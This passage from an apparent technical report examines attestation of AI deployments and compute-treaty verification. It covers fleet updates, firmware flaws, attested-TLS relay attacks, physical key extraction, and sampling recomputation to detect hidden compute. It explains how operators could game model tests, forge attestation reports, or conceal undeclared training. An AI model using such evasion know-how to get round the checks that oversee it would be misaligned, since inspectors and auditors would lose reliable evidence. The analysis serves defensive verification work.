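The owner can see the test program, so they can train the model to do well on it. They can also run several tests and publish only the favourable certificates. An auditor can prevent some of this by choosing the test and keeping its questions secret, as in the confidential evaluations piloted by the UK AI Security Institute. The system also depends on the enclave remaining secure, because Akkus and Rimac exclude physical and side-channel attacks from their threat model.

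After any test inside an enclave, somebody must check that the public service uses the same weights. CACTEE lists a hash for each file, so the auditor can compare them directly if the service hashes the same files in the same way. But the operator can also change the model's answers by adding a system prompt after the test, in which case the auditor would have to run the test again.

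## Keeping attestation valid across a changing fleet

A matching hash and a signed test result both refer to one release of the software. A service on thousands of servers changes its software regularly, and its chips need new firmware when researchers find a flaw. After each change, verifiers have to accept the new version and eventually reject the old one. Correctly updated servers stop working if verifiers take too long to accept the new version, while a delay in rejecting the old one lets an operator keep running software with a known flaw.

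### One software update

Suppose a company runs a language model on 1,000 servers with release 6 of its software and wants to move to release 7. A key server gives the key for the model's weights only to enclaves that pass attestation. The update takes these steps:

1. Engineers build release 7, with a reproducible build if outsiders are to check the result.
2. They compute the new reference values, one for each hardware combination that changes the measurement.
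3. The company publishes the release and its values in a transparency log.
4. The key server and all other verifiers add the new values to the old ones. They must do this before the first server restarts, or that server will get no key.
5. The company installs release 7 on 10 servers, then on 100, then on the rest. Both releases are valid during this time.
6. Once the last server has moved, the verifiers delete the values for release 6.

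The log in step 3 makes a secret release detectable, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software, as Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out. The group, an industry body that writes standards for security chips, considers it impossible to audit every piece of software. It suggests that each vendor undergo one thorough audit that all cloud customers can rely on.

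The overlap in step 5 lets the company go back to release 6 if release 7 fails. It also lets anyone who controls a server pick the release with the weakness they want to exploit. If release 7 closes a security hole, the company should keep the overlap short, even though this leaves less time to find faults in release 7.

Step 6 does not stop a server that already has the key. Verifiers may download their lists only at intervals, accept an earlier attestation result for some time, and let an enclave keep its key for a fixed period. In the worst case these delays add up:

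longest use after withdrawal = update interval of the list + lifetime of a result + lifetime of the key

If the list is updated every hour, results last a day and keys last a week, a server could run release 6 for up to 8 days and 1 hour after its withdrawal. This limit holds only if release 6 deletes the key on time. If the flaw is in the code that deletes the key, the company has to encrypt the weights again with a new key, and any copy of the weights that has already leaked remains usable.

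Some updates do not change the measurement. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes servers that receive their applications after they start. The hardware's report covers the server's basic software but not the applications, so two servers with different applications can produce the same measurement. This leaves fewer reference values to maintain, but if the key server relied on the measurement alone, any program on an approved server could fetch another program's key. The company therefore had to add a separate identity for each application, which its key server checks before releasing a key.

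### A firmware flaw

The operator chooses when to release new software, but a firmware flaw forces a change on everyone who uses the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one such flaw, found by researchers at ETH Zurich. A malicious cloud host could interfere with a server's start-up so that AMD's memory protection was not properly in place, even though the machine reported that it was. The host could then read an enclave's memory and forge attestation reports. The researchers told AMD in August 2025 and published the flaw in April 2026. They had confirmed it on one generation of server processors, and AMD listed firmware updates for that generation and two earlier ones.

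Machines whose firmware is older than the corrected version should lose trusted status. The flaw lets an attacker forge reports, but a verifier can still recognise these machines if the attacker cannot obtain the newer firmware's signing key. AMD's signing keys depend on the firmware version, so a forged report from an unpatched chip should still carry the old version's signature.

The chip maker decides which version counts as corrected, but whoever sets the verifier's policy decides whether to require it. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes Cocos AI, a platform on which several organisations can compute with confidential data, where each customer's policy file sets the lowest firmware version they will accept. One customer may therefore reject a server that another still trusts.

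A strict customer might reject all unpatched machines on the day the update appears. If the company can patch 100 of its 1,000 servers a day, and a patched server returns to work the next morning, the choice of deadline has these effects:

| Deadline for patching | Days of service from unpatched servers | Days of service lost |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0 | 5,500 |
| After 5 days | 4,000 | 1,500 |
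| After 10 days | 5,500 | 0 |

The figures are in server-days. They are invented, but they illustrate why verifiers tend to be lenient, because lost service is visible at once, while an unpatched server may never cause harm. In practice the delay can be far longer than ten days. Unmitigated Risk cites a 2022 study, SGX.Fail, which found that vulnerable Intel machines were still trusted months after their flaws were disclosed.

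No deadline helps before a vulnerability is disclosed. In the AMD case, verifiers had no public reason to reject the affected machines for about eight months. After disclosure, reports that auditors had already collected from vulnerable machines also lose much of their value, because nobody can tell a forged report from a real one. This matters for signed records meant to settle disputes years later, such as the proposed records of grant assessments.

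### 360 configurations

A large fleet rarely consists of identical machines. If a company has 4 types of processor, 3 types of accelerator, 5 firmware versions and 6 software releases in service, it may have to approve this many configurations:

4 × 3 × 5 × 6 = 360

Each further software release would add 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 combinations. Some combinations will not exist in practice, but components can also be split into smaller parts, which raises the count. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* happens to reach the same total by counting start-up software alone. Three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three start-up file systems give 72 valid combinations for one hardware model, or 360 for five.

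Identical software can produce different register values because some machines start their components, and therefore measure them, in a slightly different order each time. Manufacturers also add data in undocumented formats, and most do not publish reference values for their firmware. Organisations therefore record the values of a machine they believe to be sound and compare other machines' values with them. If somebody tampered with that machine beforehand, the tampered software becomes the approved version.

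The verifier can shorten the list by checking each component separately. The machine sends a log of everything it measured during start-up, and the verifier repeats the hash calculation from the log. If the result equals the signed register value, the measurements in the log are authentic, and the verifier can compare each one with a list of approved values for that component. It then needs only 4 + 3 + 5 + 6 = 18 entries, and a new release adds one. The verifier has to rely on the hashes and not on the text describing each log entry, because that text is often left out of the calculation, which lets an attacker change it undetected. With separate lists, the verifier also accepts all 360 combinations, including any that nobody has tested.

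A signed policy shortens the list further. The company's security team signs a statement of which values are acceptable, and the verifier stores only the team's public key. At each update the team signs a new statement, and the verifier does not have to change anything. Adapted to the invented fleet, Unmitigated Risk's comparison of the methods looks like this:

| Method | What the verifier stores | Change for a new release | Whom the verifier has to trust |
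|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | up to 360 values | up to 60 new values | whoever computed the values |
| Separate checks of the log | 18 entries and some rules | 1 new entry | also whoever explains the log's format |
| Signed policy | one public key | none | whoever holds the signing key |
| Identity of the machine only | the machines' identities | none | the operator, for all the software |

A signed policy works well inside a company, where the security team wants to know that servers run the software it approved. It is much less useful to an outside auditor if the operator holds the signing key, because a valid signature then proves only that the operator approved its own software. The auditor could hold the key instead, or require a second signature and a public log of all policies. Policies also need an expiry date or a version number, so that an operator cannot present an old policy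 that still allows release 6.

Automation can introduce new errors. In August 2026, Edgeless Systems published a critical security notice for its enclave platform, Contrast, because the policies Contrast generated did not detect every substituted program.

### Shared formats and TrustMee

RFC 9334, the attestation architecture of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), also known as RATS, divides the verifier's work between two roles. The verifier, in the narrower RATS sense, checks the evidence against reference values. The *relying party* then decides what to do with the result, for example whether to send its data.

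Attestation can follow two models. In the *passport model*, the server has its evidence checked in advance and shows the signed result to each client. In the *background-check model*, the client receives the evidence and either checks it or passes it on for checking. The passport model saves work when thousands of clients use the same server, but the signed result stays usable until it expires, so withdrawing approval takes longer to have an effect.

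There are also standard formats for the evidence, results and reference values, which make results easier to read, but the underlying evidence still differs from maker to maker. Intel and AMD use different report layouts, certificate chains and fields for the same purpose, and cloud providers may wrap the reports in their own formats. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Trustee, an open-source verification program with 11 checking modules, which treats Intel's and AMD's enclaves on ordinary servers and on Microsoft's Azure as four separate platforms. The modules have to read data that an attacker may have prepared, and an exploitable bug in one could compromise the checks for every platform.

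TrustMee, by researchers from Aalto University, Ericsson and Ghent University, moves this code out of the verifier. A check has four steps:

1. The server sends its evidence and identifies a small checking program, which the chip maker would normally write and sign.
2. The verification service obtains this program, computes its hash and runs it in a sandbox, where it cannot reach the service's own keys.
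3. The checking program examines the signatures and certificates and translates the evidence into a standard list of claims.
4. The service compares the claims with its policy, confirms that the policy allows this checking program, and signs the result.

The server chooses the program that checks it, so a dishonest server could send one that approves everything. That program would fail step 4 because its hash and signer would not match the policy. However, TrustMee cannot detect a bug in a checking program that the chip maker has signed.

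TrustMee has checking programs for AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and SGX, and two kinds of software evidence. Once a program had loaded, checking Intel's evidence took about as long as in Trustee, and checking AMD's took less than 3 milliseconds longer. None of the five handles GPU reports, which an AI service would need. TrustMee also leaves the 360 configurations unchanged, because somebody still has to decide which claims are acceptable. The checking programs also have to be updated and withdrawn. Their signatures expire, which limits how long an attacker can reuse an old version with a known bug.

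### Who runs the verification service

Customers can run the verification software themselves, as Cocos AI's customers do, but many organisations prefer to buy the service. Google and Microsoft offer verification for their own clouds, which is convenient. However, Unmitigated Risk argues that the customer still has to trust the provider if the provider both runs the enclave and checks its report.

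There is still a reasonable case for involving the cloud provider. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the provider can check things that customers cannot easily see, such as whether a device came through the expected supply chain and is in the right data centre. The group proposes that providers pass on a few of these findings, including serial numbers, while customers check the manufacturer's certificates themselves. It accepts that this would not be enough if a government forced the provider to install compromised software.

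Intel sells an alternative called Intel Trust Authority, which checks enclaves on other companies' servers. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026) announced that every virtual machine on its platform would offer a result signed by Intel, and described Intel as a third party with "no operational stake in the workload". Intel does have a commercial stake in the reputation of its chips, so it may be slow to declare many of them untrustworthy. But anyone who uses an Intel enclave already has to trust Intel's keys, so using Intel's service means trusting fewer new parties than most other services require.

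Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* describes a plan by DigiCert, which issues website certificates, to attest systems in Google's cloud. DigiCert makes neither the chips nor the cloud, but it developed the service with Google. It would add more independence by examining the hardware's evidence itself than by certifying findings that Google supplies. A treaty inspector would probably want to run the verification software on their own computers and use outside services only as a second opinion.

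### Reports that are not bound to the connection

An operator can forward a genuine report from another machine, so developers usually include a hash of the enclave's public key in the report. In 2026 a group led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that this defence is weaker than many developers had assumed.

*Attested TLS* adds attestation to TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections. A TLS connection begins with a *handshake*, in which client and server agree on the secret keys that will encrypt their data. Several products send the attestation report during the handshake. The report can include the enclave's temporary public key and the client's nonce, but not anything derived from the final encryption key, which does not exist yet. The report is therefore not bound to the encrypted connection that follows. An attacker who has the enclave's temporary private key can pass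 on the genuine report and then take over the connection from another machine.

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) analyze seven ways to bind a report to a connection during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks, and found that none of the seven prevented this attack. The flaw in Cocos AI received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 and a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

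The attacker must first extract the private key from the enclave. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* leaves out this condition, but NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the official US record, states it and gives physical access and side-channel attacks as possible methods. The connection is protected as long as the key stays secret, and Miladinovic and colleagues, who develop Cocos AI, accept that their design depended entirely on that assumption.

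Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that attested TLS protocols do not verify which server has answered. An attacker can redirect a connection to any server that runs the same software in an enclave. If they have broken into one such enclave anywhere, they can use it against clients of all the others. A company that patches 999 of its 1,000 servers may therefore still leave many of its customers exposed through the unpatched one.

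The official record for CVE-2026-33697 covers only Cocos AI, but the researchers consider other products vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

| Product | Position by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 | flaw published in March, with no patch available at the time |
| Sample implementation from a Confidential Computing Consortium group | archived in July |
| Privasys's connection software | flaw acknowledged in July; two libraries moved to a different method in September |
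| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | first notice in July; a further relay flaw affects versions before 1.16.0 |
| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |

The additional flaw in Contrast has its own identifier, and OffSeq rates it critical in *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026). Trail of Bits did not find the relay problem when it reviewed WhatsApp's service. Miladinovic and colleagues take this miss as a reason to use formal analysis as well as expert review.

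Tschofenig, Sheffer and their co-authors withdrew their proposed IETF standard for attested TLS on 23 July 2026. A successor by some of the same people adds attestation after the handshake, but Sardar and colleagues argue that its handshake part still does not prevent relay attacks. Their paper is an individual contribution to the IETF and does not represent its position.

Enclave vendors have objected to headlines about a broken trust mechanism. Writing for the vendor Anjuna, Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of connecting a report to a network session, and that the chip's root of trust remains sound. This is correct, since the attack uses a genuine report. Van Lare recommends attesting each enclave first, then giving those that pass a shared secret, which they need to open the connection. He claims that an impostor could then never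 join the connection. But an attacker's server running the same software in a genuine enclave would also pass, unless the key server accepts only known machines. And someone who can extract a temporary key from an enclave might extract the shared secret too.

Sardar and colleagues overstate the weakness of attested TLS when they call it one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They base this on its severity score of 7.5, compared with 5.9 for the AMD flaw found at ETH Zurich. But the AMD flaw gives a malicious host direct access to an enclave's memory, while the relay attack works only after someone has stolen a key.

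As a fix, they recommend attesting after the handshake. The client and server open the encrypted connection, and the enclave then produces a report that includes a value derived from the connection's secret keys, so a report from one connection is no longer valid for another. The client must wait to send confidential data until it has checked the report, which adds a short delay. Privasys has made this change, and *Why your RA-TLS private key is the weakest link*, an article on Google Cloud's security forum, describes a similar shift in the IETF's work.

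A client can also repeat this kind of check during a long connection to notice when a verifier has withdrawn a release. MITRE, Fr0ntierX and Invary published a draft framework for this continuous attestation in 2026. Continuous attestation can reveal changes since start-up only if the enclave takes new measurements as it runs.

### Debugging what nobody may look into

When an ordinary server malfunctions, an engineer can log in, read detailed logs, stop the program at a chosen point or copy its memory for analysis. Doing any of these in an enclave would expose the data it is supposed to protect. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed the danger by turning on a running enclave's debugging mode after it had passed attestation. The host could then decrypt the enclave's memory, and the software inside did not detect this.

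Operators must therefore decide in advance what engineers may do. In one widely used system for running programs in enclaves, a policy lists the programs, commands and debugging functions that the host may request. Trustee shows a customer only the hash of this policy. One of the checking programs written by Sadri Sinaki and colleagues extracts the actual permissions, so that a customer can reject an enclave that allows debugging.

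Suppose the company's service crashes on one request in 100,000. Its engineers cannot look at the request, which may contain a customer's medical records. They can try to reproduce the crash on a test machine with invented data. If that fails, they can add a line to the program that records, say, the length of the input. But this changes the measurement, so it requires a new build, new reference values, an entry in the transparency log and another staged rollout. Somebody also has to check that the recorded data doesn't reveal anything confidential.

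Attestation itself can fail for no good reason, and the cost of a false alarm grows with the size of the system. If each accelerator has a probability *q* of failing a check by mistake, independently of the others, the chance that a group of *n* passes is:

chance that all pass = (1 − q)ⁿ

If *q* is one in a thousand, a group of eight passes 99.2% of the time and a rack of 72 passes 93% of the time. A training run on 8,000 accelerators would pass about once in 3,000 attempts if a single failure stopped it. The Trusted Computing Group warns that large AI systems have almost no spare parts and need nearly every component to work, so widespread failures can leave a whole computer idle. It also warns that a wrong result can condemn hardware worth millions. An operator who expects most failed checks to be false alarms will be tempted to let the machines run anyway, and a real attack could then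 go unnoticed.

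## Trusting the hardware when its owner is the adversary

Even with a perfect list of approved software, a verifier can accept a forged report if somebody has copied a chip's signing key. An administrator with only software access should not be able to get that key. But the company that owns the server can also open the case, and enclave hardware makers don't claim to protect against that.

### Which attackers the products address

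ANSSI sorts attackers into four groups. Chip makers claim protection against the first two in this table and exclude the others:

| Attacker | What they can do | ANSSI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same server | run programs next to the enclave | ordinary virtual machines should suffice, and an enclave adds a layer |
| A dishonest administrator | control the hypervisor and change software before it starts | attest all the software and harden it against the host |
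| Someone with physical access, such as a dishonest cloud company | reach the memory and the connections between components | use a trusted provider or guarded hardware of one's own |
| The chip maker, a supplier, or a state that can coerce them | copy the keys behind the signatures | examine the whole supply chain if the data are highly sensitive |

ANSSI advises customers not to rely on enclaves if they consider the cloud provider hostile, because enclaves have too many known weaknesses that an active attacker could exploit. It also criticizes commercial providers for often presenting enclaves as equivalent to running software on one's own premises.

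For ordinary cloud business, the chip makers' limits are reasonable, because a cloud company would risk far more than it gained by spying on a customer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google until 2025. She thinks it is a mistake to expect an enclave to exclude the host completely. She sees the benefit as making it hard for anyone to order a provider to hand over customers' data, since one whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions.

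This deterrent is weaker when the verifier is checking the owner's claims. A company might want to hide that it serves a cheaper or less safe model than the one it announced. A state might want to train a model that a treaty forbids, and its staff may regard secrecy as a duty. Gloria Z points out that such a state could get access to the machines in advance, influence chip makers and draw on its intelligence services. It could also practise on spare machines for as long as it liked.

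### Attacks through the host's software

The owner also controls the hypervisor, which is the best position for side-channel attacks. ANSSI writes that researchers have regularly bypassed enclave protections over the past ten years, and that the vendors themselves do not consider some side channels closed. In 2026, researchers from UC San Diego, CISPA and Google presented TDXRay, which reconstructed, word for word, the prompts users sent to a language model running in a TDX enclave, without breaking the encryption.

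If the host can read prompts, that is a serious failure for a private chat service. An auditor who only wants to know which model ran could tolerate it, because reading a prompt doesn't let the host change the attestation report. A leaked signing key is worse for the auditor, because whoever has it can forge a report describing any software.

Gloria Z considers these problems numerous but fixable, and says that makers could patch well-known attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. But patches cannot replace secrets fused into a chip at the factory. In March 2026 the security researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted a root key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel chip for consumer devices. He did not demonstrate this on a server processor.

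### What researchers showed in October 2025

In October 2025, researchers showed that physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 were enough to extract keys that underpin Intel's attestation from current servers (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). Earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at about $170,000. The servers had Intel's highest trust status, so checking for outdated firmware would not have flagged them. With the keys, the researchers could sign an attestation report for any software and run that software without an enclave.

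The result for AMD is narrower. On servers with AMD's Zen 5 processors, the group extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they obtained attestation keys "in some cases", but the cases in their summary involve Intel hardware. A stolen program key can still be enough to impersonate an enclave, because the relay attacks on attested TLS start from a stolen connection key.

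The researchers undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation without stealing a key from Nvidia. A forged Intel report let them present another computer's genuine Nvidia report as their own, and their AI workloads passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection. The verifier had no reliable evidence of which machine the GPU was in.

Intel and AMD both replied on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope.

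Neither company had promised this protection, but customers cannot expect a patch like the one AMD released for the flaw found at ETH Zurich. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in existing processors. In 2026 the researchers still expected the attack to work for the foreseeable future. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had stronger memory protection but supported at most 512 MB. The server version gave up some of that protection to support up to 1 TB, which large AI models need. A future processor would have to provide both the stronger protection and the larger capacity.

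Accelerators have the same limit. Ansari quotes a RAND report that found the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

### Guarded buildings and exposed machines

Until better chips arrive, protection against physical attacks depends on the building's security. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres. According to the post, the October attack takes roughly 15 minutes with a server, which an outsider would struggle to get. An employee might manage it, but would probably need other people to help or ignore it.

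Many AI systems run in places without physical safeguards. A hospital may keep a diagnostic model on a server in a cupboard, and a small hosting company may rent space in a building it doesn't control. With phones, vehicles and other edge devices, the person holding the device may have a reason to cheat. Attestation still protects these machines against remote intruders. But a report from one of them is weak evidence that its owner hasn't tampered with it, so physical access limits attestation's coverage even where the hardware, software and verifier are all ready.

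Some blockchain networks let strangers contribute computers and relied on attestation instead of trusting each operator. These networks have already had to choose between openness and security. According to the Ritual developer, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so. A market that rents AI computing from thousands of small owners would face the same choice.

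### One lost key among 10,000 machines

Lost keys add up across a fleet in the same way as false alarms. If each of *n* machines has an independent probability *p* of losing its key in a given period, then:

chance of at least one loss = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01%, an invented figure, the results are:

| Machines | Chance that at least one loses its key |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
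| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

A few exposed machines can account for most of the risk. Suppose a fleet has 9,900 machines in guarded data centres, each with a 0.001% chance of losing its key, and 100 machines at customers' sites, each with a 1% chance. The chance of losing at least one key is 9% across the guarded machines and 63% across the other 100, which make up only 1% of the fleet.

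These figures apply to thieves and rogue employees, whose success or failure at one machine doesn't affect their chances at the next. An owner who decides to cheat can pick a machine and keep trying until the attack works. To guard against such an owner, the verifier should assume that at least one key is already compromised and limit what anyone holding it can do.

### Tying a report to one machine and one place

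The damage from a stolen key depends on which reports the verifier accepts.

| The verifier accepts | What one stolen key can do |
|---|---|
| any genuine chip of the right type | vouch for any number of fake machines, anywhere |
| only chips on an approved list | vouch for one listed machine, until the verifier removes it |
| only listed chips in an approved place | the same, if the forger can also pass the location check |

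An approved list also lets the verifier notice when one chip appears to be in two places at once or to do more work than one chip can. Chuang and colleagues recommend both lists and location checks, which several blockchain projects are introducing. Apple's record of the Google hardware in its fleet serves a similar purpose.

These limits reduce the harm from false claims more than the harm from leaked secrets. If one machine in 10,000 misreports its software, the verifier is wrong about 0.01% of the fleet. But if that machine receives the decryption key for a model's weights, its owner can copy the whole model.

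An ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the chip is. The Ritual developer notes that Google publishes the firmware for its TDX machines, so anyone could run it on their own server and produce a report that looks like one from Google's cloud. Intel has specified a remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The tools had not shipped when the developer wrote, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

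*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the enclave's report with evidence from the Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip in the same machine. This prevents a forger from mixing reports from different computers and gives the verifier two independent roots of trust to check. The researchers built a version on Google Cloud servers with TDX. A separate alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a particular processor is at a particular provider, which is hard to do for a large fleet.

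A verifier can also time a chip's answers. A trusted server sends a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

A reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 150 km of the server that timed it. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method could show that a chip has left the country, but not whether it is in a guarded hall or a garage in the same city. It also locates the key rather than the chip, so an owner with a copied key could answer from an ordinary computer near the server.

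Most of these methods assume that the data centre is honest and the danger comes from elsewhere. An endorsement signed by the owner, such as Google, helps a customer who trusts the company and fears an impostor, but it gives very little assurance to an inspector who suspects the owner. That inspector needs someone independent to record which chips are in the building and return to check.

Revocation, which cancels trust in a key, also depends on someone discovering the theft. With Intel's planned endorsements, resetting a machine would give it a new identity, and endorsements of the old one would lapse. This helps an honest operator recover after a break-in, but a dishonest owner would not report attacking its own server. The verifier could require regular supervised resets so that stolen keys expire even if nobody notices the theft, but every reset would take a machine out of service.

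### Dependence on the chip maker

Even if the machines were supervised, the verifier would still depend on the company that certifies their keys. Gloria Z calls the origin of the keys the hardest part of enclave hardware to accept. She doubts that a treaty could rely only on manufacturers from one country.

The same chip's attestation can convince one side but not the other. If American inspectors check a Chinese data centre full of Nvidia GPUs, they may well trust Nvidia's certificates. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would have to consider that the US government could order Nvidia to certify false keys. China might also fear that the GPUs in its own data centres contain hidden functions. The Ritual developer speculates that Intel and AMD keep copies of the keys in their processors, which a government could demand. A maker that holds no copies could still certify false keys.

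Ansari considers states a more serious threat when they compromise the supply chain than when they attack individual chips. A hidden weakness inserted during design or manufacture can affect a whole production run. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so it is easier to require security features in all of these chips. But countries that import the chips have little control over those features and may object to them as a loss of sovereignty.

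Outsiders can check few of the makers' claims. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together Nvidia's design from incomplete public information. Only the GPU's kernel module had open source code, and the paper offers reasoned guesses about the parts its researchers could not test. ANSSI adds that none of the main enclave platforms had undergone a Common Criteria evaluation, the usual international certification for security products.

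### Open designs and compulsory audits

Publishing the design of the security-critical parts can reduce this dependence. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, so specialists from rival countries can examine the same circuits. Gloria Z mentions that companies already use some open designs in commercial products, including Chromebooks. She compares this with cryptography and the Linux kernel, which competitors share partly because they can all inspect them.

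Even with an open design, the factory may have built something else, and whoever certifies the keys can still certify a false one. Researchers are working on chips that derive a key from tiny physical differences in their own silicon, so that no factory has to install one. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes this as part of a multi-year programme for open enclave hardware that is far from production. An open root of trust would not have stopped the October 2025 attack, because the weakness was in how the main memory was protected.

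Governments might get results sooner by legally requiring chip makers to show auditors their designs, factories and key ceremonies (the procedures for creating and certifying keys), with penalties for auditors who leak trade secrets. Makers could then keep their designs from the public, and the law could cover chips already in production. Gloria Z objects that an audit only moves the trust from the maker to the auditor.

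I think that understates what an audit could do.

A false key could be certified only if the maker and an independent auditor both lied, or if the auditor missed something. The auditor would have to witness every key ceremony, because an earlier visit doesn't show that a key certified later is genuine. This may be enough for a national regulator that already trusts its own auditors. A rival state would want its own experts present, which would take a treaty because no domestic law gives them the right to attend.

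### Evidence of tampering

Ansari proposes *tamper evidence* as the standard for verification, meaning that an attack should leave traces that somebody can find later. He argues that verification doesn't need chips that nobody can break into. He compares this approach with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to detect the diversion of nuclear material but cannot make it impossible.

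Ansari's standard depends on the attacker. For companies that want to avoid costs, and for well-funded groups outside government, cheating should cost more than complying. States can afford to open and alter individual chips in specialised laboratories. But he considers it economically implausible for them to alter thousands, so inspectors would need only a fair chance of finding the altered ones.

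This argument works only if one stolen key cannot sign for many machines. Suppose an owner wants to hide the work of 100 machines in a fleet of 10,000, and inspectors examine 100 at random for signs of tampering. If the verifier accepts any genuine chip, the owner can tamper with one machine and use its key to sign for all 100. The inspectors then have a 1% chance of examining that machine. If each machine has to sign with its own listed key, the owner must tamper with all 100, and the inspectors have about a 64% chance of examining at least one of them.

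Both figures assume that tampering leaves a trace. KU Leuven (2025) reports that its researchers' Battering RAM attack can be carried out on Intel and AMD servers without leaving one. Current servers therefore don't meet Ansari's standard by themselves. They would need seals or tamper-proof enclosures that record every opening and that the owner can't replace unnoticed. Repairs would also break seals, so someone would have to witness each repair or accept a steady number of unexplained openings.

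Seals cannot reveal a weakness that was in the chip when it arrived. To find one, inspectors would have to cut open a sample of chips and compare the circuits with the approved design, which the maker would first have to show them.

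## Computation that attestation does not report, and other ways to check it

Inspectors can witness every key ceremony, seal every server and receive a valid report from every enclave they know about, and still not know everything the data centre computes. Each report covers one enclave, and the operator can start another beside it or use a machine that never sends a report.

According to Gloria Z, an inspector has to establish that the operator's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that the declarations are complete. Attestation can help with the first two, but establishing completeness requires evidence from outside the enclaves.

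### What 1% of a data centre can do

Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs whose operator declares that they only run certain approved models. Each GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the operator secretly uses 1% of the capacity for something else:

hidden speed = 0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

time to reach 10²⁴ operations = 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

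The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has proposed a treaty on advanced AI, uses 10²⁴ operations as its strict threshold. The operator could therefore cross it in under four months while 99% of the data centre complied fully. This assumes that the GPUs run at full speed. At 40% of that speed, the hidden job would take about 289 days.

The example needs just 100 GPUs, which would be 0.1% of the GPUs in a data centre with 100,000. The percentage that an inspector can tolerate therefore shrinks as the data centre grows.

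Requiring a report from every GPU would leave less computation unreported. But the operator could restart a GPU with different software between two reports, and the reports cannot show that the inspector's list includes every GPU.

### Recomputing a sample of the declared work

In *recomputation*, a trusted machine repeats some of the declared work and compares the results. It takes these steps:

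1. For each job, the operator declares the hashes of the model, input, settings and output, and keeps the data behind them.
2. Once the declarations are final, the verifier picks some of them at random.
3. The operator sends the data for those jobs to the trusted machine, which runs them again.
4. The verifier learns whether the results match.

The order matters, because an operator who knew the sample in advance could do only those jobs honestly. If a share *f* of the declarations is false and the verifier checks *n* of them:

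chance of finding at least one false declaration = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of false declarations | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 27% |

The formula does not depend on the total number of declarations, so 300 checks work as well for a billion jobs as for a million. Recomputation can also catch changes that the software measurement missed. If an operator raises a filter's threshold to 0.99, recomputing a sampled answer that the original filter would have blocked reveals the change. If one answer in 1,000 is of this kind, 300 checks have a 26% chance of including at least one.

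Random sampling is less likely to catch one large false declaration among millions of small ones. The verifier can improve the odds by selecting each job with probability proportional to the computation it used.

The sample never includes undeclared work. In the 1% example, every declaration could be true, so no number of checks would reveal undeclared work.

The trusted machine has to run the model, so the operator will want to protect the weights. An enclave can do this, or the two sides can jointly guard a small cluster. The cluster is the better choice if the operator might open the machine and extract its keys.

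Checking a model's answer takes less machine time than generating it, because the model writes token by token, while a verifier who already has the whole answer can process all the tokens in parallel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports a three- to fivefold gain in throughput, which means a check takes roughly 20 to 33% of the machine time needed to generate the answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Gradient, a company that develops decentralised AI, claim in *VeriLLM* that a check takes only about 1% of the original computation. Their formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and answer, although the verifier has to process the answer too. The higher estimate is safer for planning. At that rate, checking 300 answers out of a million would add about 0.01% to the computing bill.

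### Why an honest repeat can give a different result

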